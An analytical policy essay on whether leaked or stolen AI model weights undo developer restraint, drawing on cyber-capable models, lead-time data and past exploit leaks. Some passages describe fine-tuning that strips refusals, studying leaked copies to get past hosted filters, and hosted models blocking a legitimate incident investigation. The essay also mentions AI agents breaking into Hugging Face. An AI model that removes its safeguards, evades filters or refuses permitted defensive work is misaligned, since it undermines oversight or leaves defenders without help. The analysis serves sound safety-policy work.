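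Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling the public access to a stolen model, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. That is a good reason to expect few ordinary customers, but criminals might pay more for a version without filters, and one operator with a data centre could serve thousands of them. The share of misusers who can use a leaked model could then jump within days, even if hardly any could run it themselves.

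The work of adapting a copy depends on when the thief took it. A finished model already follows instructions, so the thief mainly has to remove its refusals. A copy from partway through training, which is what numbat is supposed to be, only continues whatever text it receives. Somebody would have to teach it to follow instructions, as the Stanford group did with LLaMA, but on a model about 2,000 times larger. Training also needs more memory than running the model.

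For computer attacks, the model itself can increasingly do most of the work for people who lack the skill. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these published fixes to develop attacks on six recent versions of the browser, on its own and for about $1,000 of computing per version.

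A model can replace more skill in some fields than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that these networks have no active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Someone who had the weights and was planning a biological attack would still need materials, a laboratory and practice.

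Premise 1 therefore becomes true for different people at different times. An intelligence service that steals a model probably has the hardware and staff to use it at once. A criminal group might need weeks or months after a public leak, mostly to arrange computing power. A novice may have to wait until somebody sells access, and even then may be unable to carry out a plan that depends on laboratory work.

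### Does the cost of running a model protect it?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that stolen weights may become less valuable as companies improve their models by putting more computing power into inference, which means running the finished model, rather than into training. A model that "thinks" for longer before it answers uses more inference, which a thief still has to pay for.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4, while companies use 100 times more inference on each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost of $78 million would fall to about $5 million in two years. If the thief wanted to use the model as widely as companies use theirs, inference would cost much more than the training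 had.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective scale = training + 0.7 × inference

Using 100 times more inference compute makes a model about as capable as one trained with 25 times more compute. A thief who can't pay for the extra inference gets the weights but not the improvement.

The argument is strongest for a thief who wants to run a business or speed up a whole country's research, and much weaker for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which is a lot for a chatbot's answer but very little for a way into other people's computers. According to Ord, extra inference also helps most on tasks with checkable solutions, such as programming. Breaking into a system is often such a task, because the attacker can see whether the attempt worked.

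Training also seems to have advanced beyond the level of GPT-4. Nolan quotes a draft Anthropic announcement, from an earlier leak, that described Mythos as larger, more capable and more expensive than the company's previous models. If bigger models still bring large gains, a thief who steals their weights gets more capability without paying to train it. Ord noted that a company could also use heavy inference during training to produce better examples for the next model to learn from. A thief who stole that next model would get the benefit of the inference without paying for it.

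Running costs are meanwhile falling, though a stolen model benefits from only part of the fall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, and that inference can improve much faster than raw chip speed suggests. A thief can use better chips and software to run an old copy more cheaply, but more capacity won't help every thief equally. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else.

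The rest of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins and discounts, so the difference in computing costs may be smaller. But somebody who had stolen Opus 4.5 would have had to run a model that size, and five months later could have downloaded a cheaper one that did those tasks just as well.

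High inference costs delay the spread of a leaked model, especially to people with little money, but they don't stop it. The more expensive the leaked model is to run, the more likely ordinary misusers are to get the same abilities from an open-weight model first.

### Lead time

A model's lead time is the number of months between when it is finished and when the people of concern can get an equally capable one. Nobody can measure this directly, because companies don't usually announce when they finish a model. The closest substitute is how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

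In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones on an index of general ability. He counted from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high as the open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because the gap widens by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

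Other general measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged four months over the period from January 2026 into the spring. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models and might want the gap to look small, but its estimate is longer than Raschka's.

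The gap is wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's newer tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found the Moonshot model, whose weights came out in November, comparable to an Anthropic model from June, a gap of about five months.

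The delay can be much longer on the most dangerous tasks than on average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July. But when the US standards agency NIST tested whether it could write attacks that take full control of a target, it failed in all 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in about 20 of 41. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore look at the delay for the particular harm it fears.

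Measured gaps also leave out the time a model spends inside the company. Anthropic had drafted an announcement of Mythos by late March 2026 and gave selected defenders a preview in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3, released in August, as a model that can also build complete attacks on its own and has no meaningful safeguards. The public gap for this ability was therefore about four months, but the lead time was at least five. Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution worked, but they cite more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found in critical software with the preview.

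Lead time limits how long withholding a model can matter, whether or not it leaks. Let T be the lead time in months, t the month in which the model leaks, and d the number of months a leaked copy then takes to reach some group of would-be misusers. After the leak, withholding the model can keep its abilities from that group for at most

min(T − t, d)

months, meaning whichever of the two numbers is smaller. Suppose that T is six months and that the leak comes after two. The values of d here are invented, except that the first is close to what happened with LLaMA.

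| What has happened | Time to reach the group (d) | Most that withholding can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public leak of a laptop-sized model | 1 week | 1 week |
| Public leak of a very large model | 3 months | 3 months |
| Private theft, and the thief shares nothing | Never | 4 months |
| No leak | Never | 4 months |

If a thief keeps a stolen model private, withholding it from everyone else can still achieve as much as before. Even without a leak, though, the developer has only four months left. A supporter of the argument can fairly say that withholding a model won't keep its abilities from criminals permanently.

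The same limit applies to the damage from the leak. If an equal open-weight model would have arrived in month six anyway, a leak in month two can bring misuse forward by four months at most, and a leak in month five by only one. Banerjee similarly argues that stolen weights aren't worth much to a buyer who can download something nearly as good a few months later.

Any of these numbers could change. A leak could shorten the lead time if other developers distilled the stolen model into their own. The lead time could grow if the companies that publish the strongest open models stopped doing so, or if governments stopped them. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

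If a company gives defenders each new model several months before comparable open-weight models appear, the defenders can stay ahead for as long as the company does. A leak shortens that head start only for the model that leaked. Defenders get a new head start with the next model, provided that nobody steals it too.

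## What withholding, safeguards and staged release still do

Premise 2 of the argument against restraint, that nothing the developer does after a leak changes what would-be misusers can do, is nearly true of people who already have a working copy. Whether it holds for everyone else depends on the kind of restraint, since refusing to sell a model, filtering requests on a server and leaving dangerous material out of the training data affect different people.

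### Keeping the model off the market

A developer that withholds its model from the public keeps out everyone who can't get it some other way. After unauthorised access, withholding still keeps out everyone except the intruders, and the developer can shut them out too. After a private theft, it keeps out everyone except the thief and whoever the thief supplies. After a public leak of a very large model, it still keeps out anyone who lacks the chips or the engineers to run it.

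That last group is large because a hosted service does nearly all the work for its customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a customer could have the model read a million tokens of code and write 100,000 tokens of analysis for $37.50. Someone running a leaked model of the size burner22 described would first have to get it working across 85 chips, and would pay about $255 an hour to rent them all.

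An organisation that keeps its chips busy, however, might pay no more to run the leaked model than a customer would pay for the service. An hour on those chips costs as much as about two million tokens of Mythos Preview's output, and a well-run cluster can answer many requests at once. Withholding the service does most to stop people who would misuse the model occasionally and have little money or patience.

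The service also includes software that isn't in the weights. To carry out a long task, a model needs software that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps track of what it has tried. Anthropic built such tools for finding security holes and, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), gives them to trusted security teams on request. A thief who took only the weights would have to build a substitute. That probably wouldn't delay a skilled group for long, because a model that is good at hacking is also good at writing software.

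A stolen copy also gets no updates. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June, then 5.1, then 5.2 in November, by which time a preview copy stolen in April would have been three versions behind. The thief could train the copy further, but the developer would still decide who could use the newer versions.

After a model leaks publicly, withholding it restricts law-abiding people the most. A hospital's security team is less likely than a criminal gang to run a stolen copy, so it has to get access from the developer. This is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but a much weaker reason to sell the model to everybody, since that would also supply criminals who couldn't run the leaked copy.

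### Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers

Hosted safeguards don't cover a stolen copy, but they still apply to everyone who uses the developer's service, including would-be misusers who know about the leak but can't use a file of several terabytes.

Monitoring also shows a developer what kinds of misuse people attempt on its service and which tricks they use to get past the filters. The developer can then close their accounts, warn other companies and give evidence to the police. After a leak, its own service may be its best source of information about what criminals want from the model.

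Monitoring conflicts with privacy, because many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system meant to provide both, which checks automatically for misuse without keeping any of the customer's data. As a result, investigators presumably have less to go back to if they learn about an attack months later.

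A public leak can make these safeguards weaker as well as less complete. Anyone who can run the leaked copy can look for its weaknesses in private, for as long as they like, without risking an account ban. Because the hosted model has the same weights, some of what they find may also work against it. They have little need to attack the hosted model themselves, but they can pass on what they learn to people who can't run the copy.

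Attackers can study a leaked copy to find ways past a public service's safeguards, which is a reason to strengthen them. In the earlier invented example of a very large leaked model, a public service newly enabled 40 misusers with safeguards and 480 without them. Suppose that studying the copy helps attackers enough that the safeguards let through 15% of people instead of 5%. The service would then newly enable 120 misusers, but switching the safeguards off would enable another 360.

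The developer can respond by relying less on the model's own refusals, which attackers can now study on their own copy, and more on the filters around the model. The filters are separate programs that didn't leak with the weights, and the developer can change them without telling anyone. The developer can also keep training the hosted model so that it gradually differs from the leaked one.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

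Refusals rarely last in a leaked copy, because a model that has learned to refuse usually keeps the knowledge it would need to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. After a public leak, only one person with enough hardware needs to do this and post the result, so it matters very little how hard the refusals are for an average user to remove.

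O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology, out of a model from the start by filtering its training data in two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, and let through the rest, more than 90% of the data. A small language model then read the flagged documents and chose which to remove. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents.

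They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could get 46% of the questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers discarded those that other models could guess from the options alone. On a harder test, in which the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

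The more important test for a leak was whether somebody could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing protections. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics.

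Ten thousand steps is still not very many, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. Attacking a much larger model would cost more, but anyone who can pay for a few hundred steps can probably pay for a few thousand. The researchers think finding the right text would be harder. Their question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting actually dangerous material would also take expertise that a state weapons programme has but a novice who downloads a leaked model doesn't.

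For some purposes, giving the model a passage that contains the answer is an easier way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models used such passages well. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who has found the right passage can also read it, so the model adds less than it would if it could supply the answer itself.

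A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a developer could train the model without sensitive material and let trusted customers look that material up in a separate database. A university laboratory would still get full answers from the hosted service, but someone who stole only the weights would get a model that had never learned the material.

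The experiment doesn't show how well the method works on frontier models, because the models it tested were small, answered multiple-choice questions and had no chatbot training. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models weren't consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so a model can't reconstruct it from the rest.

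If they are right, hacking should be harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 fits that prediction. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept the general programming tasks.

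Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on its own test. The model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3. This may be partly because Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, whose earlier training it could no longer change.

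The published model is still very capable at hacking, as AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 showed. Moonshot aimed only to keep freely available hacking ability from exceeding what closed models already offered. By that standard the filtering may have helped, but a developer worried about theft shouldn't count on similar filtering to make a stolen model safe.

Premise 2 is true of built-in safeguards in a copy that has already leaked. The developer can't add refusals to the stolen copy or remove facts from it. But it can still decide what to leave out of its next model, which somebody may also steal.

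### Staged release before Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user typed. In February it announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller one, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

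A version of the argument about leaks soon applied to OpenAI's restraint. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI still waited more than two months to release its own version. By then, outside researchers had studied how credible people found the model's writing, and OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of it and had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

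GPT-2's staged release shows that a developer can usefully continue staging a release after an equally capable model is public, but it is a weak test of whether the delay prevented harm. GPT-2's writing was probably too poor to do much damage, whoever had it. OpenAI also published the weights at each stage, so it couldn't take a model back after releasing it.

Companies that publish dangerous open-weight models have since returned to staged release, with shorter delays. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 23 October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available on the company's own service and promised the weights by 4 November, which left Moonshot up to 12 days to decide against releasing them.

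### The Mythos preview

Anthropic tried staged release with Mythos Preview, a model that could do much more harm. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it wouldn't offer the model to the public but would give it to organisations whose software a great many people depend on, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for these organisations and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

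A handful of people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization on the day it launched. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an anonymous source, reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly. According to Fortune, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from its knowledge of the company's past practices. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared on 21 April, two weeks after the launch.

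Anthropic lost control over who was using the model for long enough that a hostile group could have done serious damage. The group that got access reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. That is reassuring but hard to check, since the claim seems to come from people close to the group. The company told reporters that it was investigating access through a vendor's systems. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach hadn't spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

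The intruders don't appear to have taken the weights, so everyone else who might have misused Mythos still had no access to it on 22 April, just as on 6 April. If Anthropic had responded by opening the model to the public, it would have given millions of people the access that a handful of unauthorised users had gained.

Anthropic kept the programme running without opening the model to everyone, and defenders went on using it. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes are the best-known result. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account of earlier work with another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for only 22 security-sensitive bugs.

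The two numbers don't measure the models' abilities exactly, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* argues that speed was what mattered, because no human team could have found so many so quickly. An attacker with the same model would have had the same advantage.

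Anthropic's partners had found 10,000 or more serious flaws by early June. This is better evidence than Firefox that continuing the programme after the intrusion was worthwhile, because Mozilla may have found many of the Firefox bugs before 7 April. If Anthropic had stopped the programme when it learned of the intruders, the partners would have lost several weeks of that work, and attackers would have gained just as much.

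Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and many of its partners were also using Mythos to write fixes. A developer deciding how long a release stage should last would therefore do better to count installed fixes than discovered flaws.

### Widening access without losing control

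On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access, which was sensible after what had happened in April.

Every additional member still gives outsiders another way to reach the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model in a given month, the chance of at least one such incident that month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A programme of that size has to assume that outsiders will sometimes get in, and has to be able to notice and remove them. Giving 200 organisations the weights on the same terms would be reckless, because the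 developer could not cut off an outsider who had copied them.

Access to later versions narrowed at times as well as widened. According to earlier notices included in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable to everyone after a US government order, and then returned for a set of American organisations. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to vetted organisations.

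In November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In June, the company had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for the general release of a model at the level of Mythos Preview. Hosted safeguards can therefore make it possible to offer a dangerous model widely in the first place, as well as limit the damage from its release. A company that abandoned them after a leak would have to either sell the model to everyone without safeguards or sell it to almost no one.

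Staged release would have been much less useful if somebody had posted the weights of Mythos Preview in April. The partners' head start over criminals would have lasted only until the criminals could run the leaked copy. Anthropic would have had good reason to bring in the next 150 organisations at once and check them less thoroughly. Even so, a power company that got the model in the first week could have begun fixing its software while attackers were still looking for chips to run the model on.

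The decision would have been harder if a thief had taken the model and kept it private. Defenders would still have been ahead of everyone except the thief, but the thief might have been the attacker they most needed to fear. That is a reason for the developer to speed up access for the organisations the thief is likely to target, but not to open the model to the public.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

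The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave critics of restraint their best example. The AI agents had left a record of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly, so the company's security team asked commercial AI models to analyse it and work out what the agents had done.

The models' safeguards blocked the work because a record of an attack is full of real attack commands, and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. The work took hours, when it would normally have taken days.

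Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind the intrusion, but it observed that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while safeguards had delayed its own investigation. After a public leak, this could become normal. Criminals would run the copy with its refusals removed, while law-abiding companies would have to use a hosted version that sometimes refused to help. A town council or a small hospital, without Hugging Face's chips and AI experts, would have found it much harder to switch models in the middle of an attack.

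Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. A critic can fairly reply that this advice depends on somebody having published such a model. The defenders in this case benefited from Z.ai's openness and were hindered by the American companies' caution.

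But the incident doesn't show that defenders need unrestricted access to the most dangerous model available. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack, which is easier than finding new flaws in well-tested software. The blocked requests are evidence that the filters were poorly targeted. A developer can fix that by exempting known defenders from the filters without exempting everyone else.

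Under vetted access, a company proves who it is and what work it does, and the developer then relaxes the filters for its account. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works this way. In June, Anthropic planned to use it to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for particular defensive tasks. Defenders who don't qualify can use weaker tools, such as Claude Security, which scans code with Anthropic's public models and suggests fixes.

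Defenders have to apply for access before they need it, because vetting is slow and attacks are fast. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so applying during the attack would have been little help. Organisations without a security team are the least likely to apply in advance. The developer could reduce this problem by vetting the firms that smaller organisations call for help after an attack, so that one approval covers hundreds of clients.

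Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Project Glasswing had only about 200 members by June. If 200,000 need access, the project had reached one in a thousand of them, and the developer can't examine the rest as carefully without a long delay. Looser checks would let in more impostors, though verified customers would still leave records and could lose their accounts.

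Some defenders will prefer their own copy of a model even if a developer approves them immediately. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house, so it didn't have to send the attackers' data, or the passwords and keys mentioned in it, to another company. A promise not to store such data helps, but the defender still has to send it. A hosted model can also become unavailable, as Mythos 5 did for all its users. A security team that relies on one needs a second model that nobody else can switch off.

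These limits are a reason to run vetted access alongside good open-weight models, and to set it up before a leak. They aren't much reason for a developer to remove safeguards for everyone. Hugging Face's investigators needed an exception for themselves, and a public service without filters would have given attackers the same help.

The table shows how each restraint holds up after each kind of loss.

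| Restraint | Unauthorised access | Private theft | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Keeps out everyone but the intruders, whom the developer can remove | Keeps out everyone but the thief and anyone the thief supplies | Keeps out people who can't run the copy: many if the model is very large, few if it is small |
| Hosted safeguards | Can still limit and record what the intruders do | Cover the developer's users but not the thief | Cover the developer's users, but need strengthening because attackers can study the copy |
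| Trained refusals | Work as well as before | The thief can remove them | One skilled person can remove them for everybody |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Still missing | Slows a thief who lacks the material or expertise to put it back | Slows novices until somebody restores the knowledge and shares the result |
| Staged release | Can continue once the developer has closed the gap | Keeps defenders ahead of everyone but the thief; likely targets need access sooner | Gives defenders a shorter head start, so they need access at once |

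## What was done after hacking tools were stolen

AI developers have little experience of losing a dangerous model, but owners of hacking tools have had their tools stolen several times. Many of these tools contain exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in somebody else's software to break into a computer. Once an exploit leaks, as with a model's weights, anyone can copy the file and the owner can't recall it. The owners' responses varied widely, and some did much more good than others.

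### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The exploit could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools online. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, though it has never published the date, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers posted one of the tools, EternalBlue, for anyone to download.

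Within days, attackers were using the published tools to install back doors on unpatched computers. On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next. It encrypted people's files and displayed a ransom demand. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost at £92 million. On 27 June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya to attack Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

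The NSA's warning didn't prevent these attacks, but it gave people a month to install the patch before the exploit became public and two months before WannaCry. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw only when the exploit was published on 14 April, it might have finished a patch at about the time WannaCry struck, and hardly anyone would have had time to install it.

Many organisations did not install the patch in the two months before WannaCry. The IT body of Britain's health service had told hospitals in March and again in April to install it. The National Audit Office found that every health organisation WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. NotPetya was harder to stop because it also stole passwords from each computer it infected and used them to log in to others, including patched ones.

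Microsoft also held back a fix for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. At first it supplied the fix only to customers who paid for extended support, and it made the fix free once WannaCry was spreading. The delay probably made little difference, because most of the infected computers ran Windows 7. But keeping a fix from people who need it is a poor kind of restraint, because a fix protects its users and is much less useful to an attacker than a finished exploit.

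The NSA's long silence may have done more harm than the public knew in 2017. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. One of the group's tools relied on a flaw that Microsoft did not patch until March 2017. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traces of an NSA attack. If so, the NSA had lost exclusive use of them without anyone breaking in, and the group's victims could have had the patch a year earlier if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw.

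### Hacking Team and FireEye

The Italian company Hacking Team sold spying software to governments. On 5 July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code and exploits. The company told its customers to stop using the software. A few days later, it announced that it could no longer control who used its technology and that terrorists and extortionists could now use it.

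That was true of anyone with enough skill, but the company could still have limited the damage. The files included an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Flash, which most people then had in their browsers. Outside researchers found the exploit and reported it to Adobe, which released a patch on 8 July. By then, criminals had already added the exploit to exploit kits, ready-made packages for attacking people who visit a website. Researchers found two more Flash exploits in the files over the following days, and Adobe patched those flaws on 14 July.

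Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm. But Hacking Team knew which exploits it owned, and could have sent Adobe the full list on the first day instead of leaving researchers to find them in the files. Some of the stolen code stayed useful much longer than the Flash exploits. In 2020, Kaspersky found spies using a modified version of a Hacking Team program that hides in a computer's firmware, where it survives even if the owner replaces the hard drive.

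FireEye, an American security company, handled the theft of its own hacking tools much better. On 8 December 2020, it announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its staff used to test customers' defences, though it didn't say exactly when. It didn't publish the tools, but on the same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that security software could use to recognise the tools, and a list of 16 known flaws to fix first.

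FireEye said it had seen nobody misuse the tools, and no major attack using them appears to have come to light since. The countermeasures are only part of the reason. None of the tools exploited a flaw unknown to software makers, and the thief never published them. The thief, which the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, also had better tools of its own.

FireEye's investigation of the theft turned out to matter more than the stolen tools, because it found that the same hackers had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds, a network management program. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed the update. FireEye made this public five days after announcing the theft. An AI developer that investigates the theft of its weights may similarly find that the thief has broken into other companies.

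### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to control computers they have broken into. Its owner, now called Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals had been using cracked copies, with the licence check removed, for years, so Fortra could easily have argued against restraint on the grounds that vetting only inconvenienced honest customers.

The developer of Cobalt Strike, a security testing tool, kept vetting buyers after cracked copies spread. Google researchers reported in 2022 that these copies were usually at least one version behind the one on sale, so vetting still kept the newest version from most criminals. Google also published rules for detecting the older versions, which let security teams block them without blocking testers who had the current one.

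In 2023, Fortra also began to pursue the illegal copies. With Microsoft and a group representing health organisations, it got a US court order to cut off servers that criminals used to run cracked copies. Microsoft linked the ransomware groups that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

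In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It had also cut the average time between finding a malicious server and shutting it down to under a week in the United States and under two weeks elsewhere.

The figures are Fortra's own and count copies rather than attacks. Some criminals moved to similar programs, such as Sliver, which is free, so the harm probably fell by less than 80%. Even so, a program that criminals had been passing around for years became harder for them to use. If Fortra had sold licences to anyone in the meantime, it would have given criminals a current version and made their servers harder to tell apart from legitimate ones.

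### The leak of the PHP flaws

In October 2026, information about two flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before defenders had the fix. The flaws, which soon became known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team knew of no way to exploit it, and every fix it considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The team worked by consensus, so work on the flaw kept stopping and restarting. The foundation, a nonprofit that funds work on PHP, called the delay "a structural failure".

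On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The developers then worked on a fix under an embargo, an agreement among those who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date.

The embargo lasted ten weeks. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online. A forum user admitted breaking the embargo and said they hadn't known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit.

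The PHP project moved the fix's release forward to 21 October, but Chainguard published it early that morning, before the official release. Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of other people's software, had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up and that the decision was wrong.

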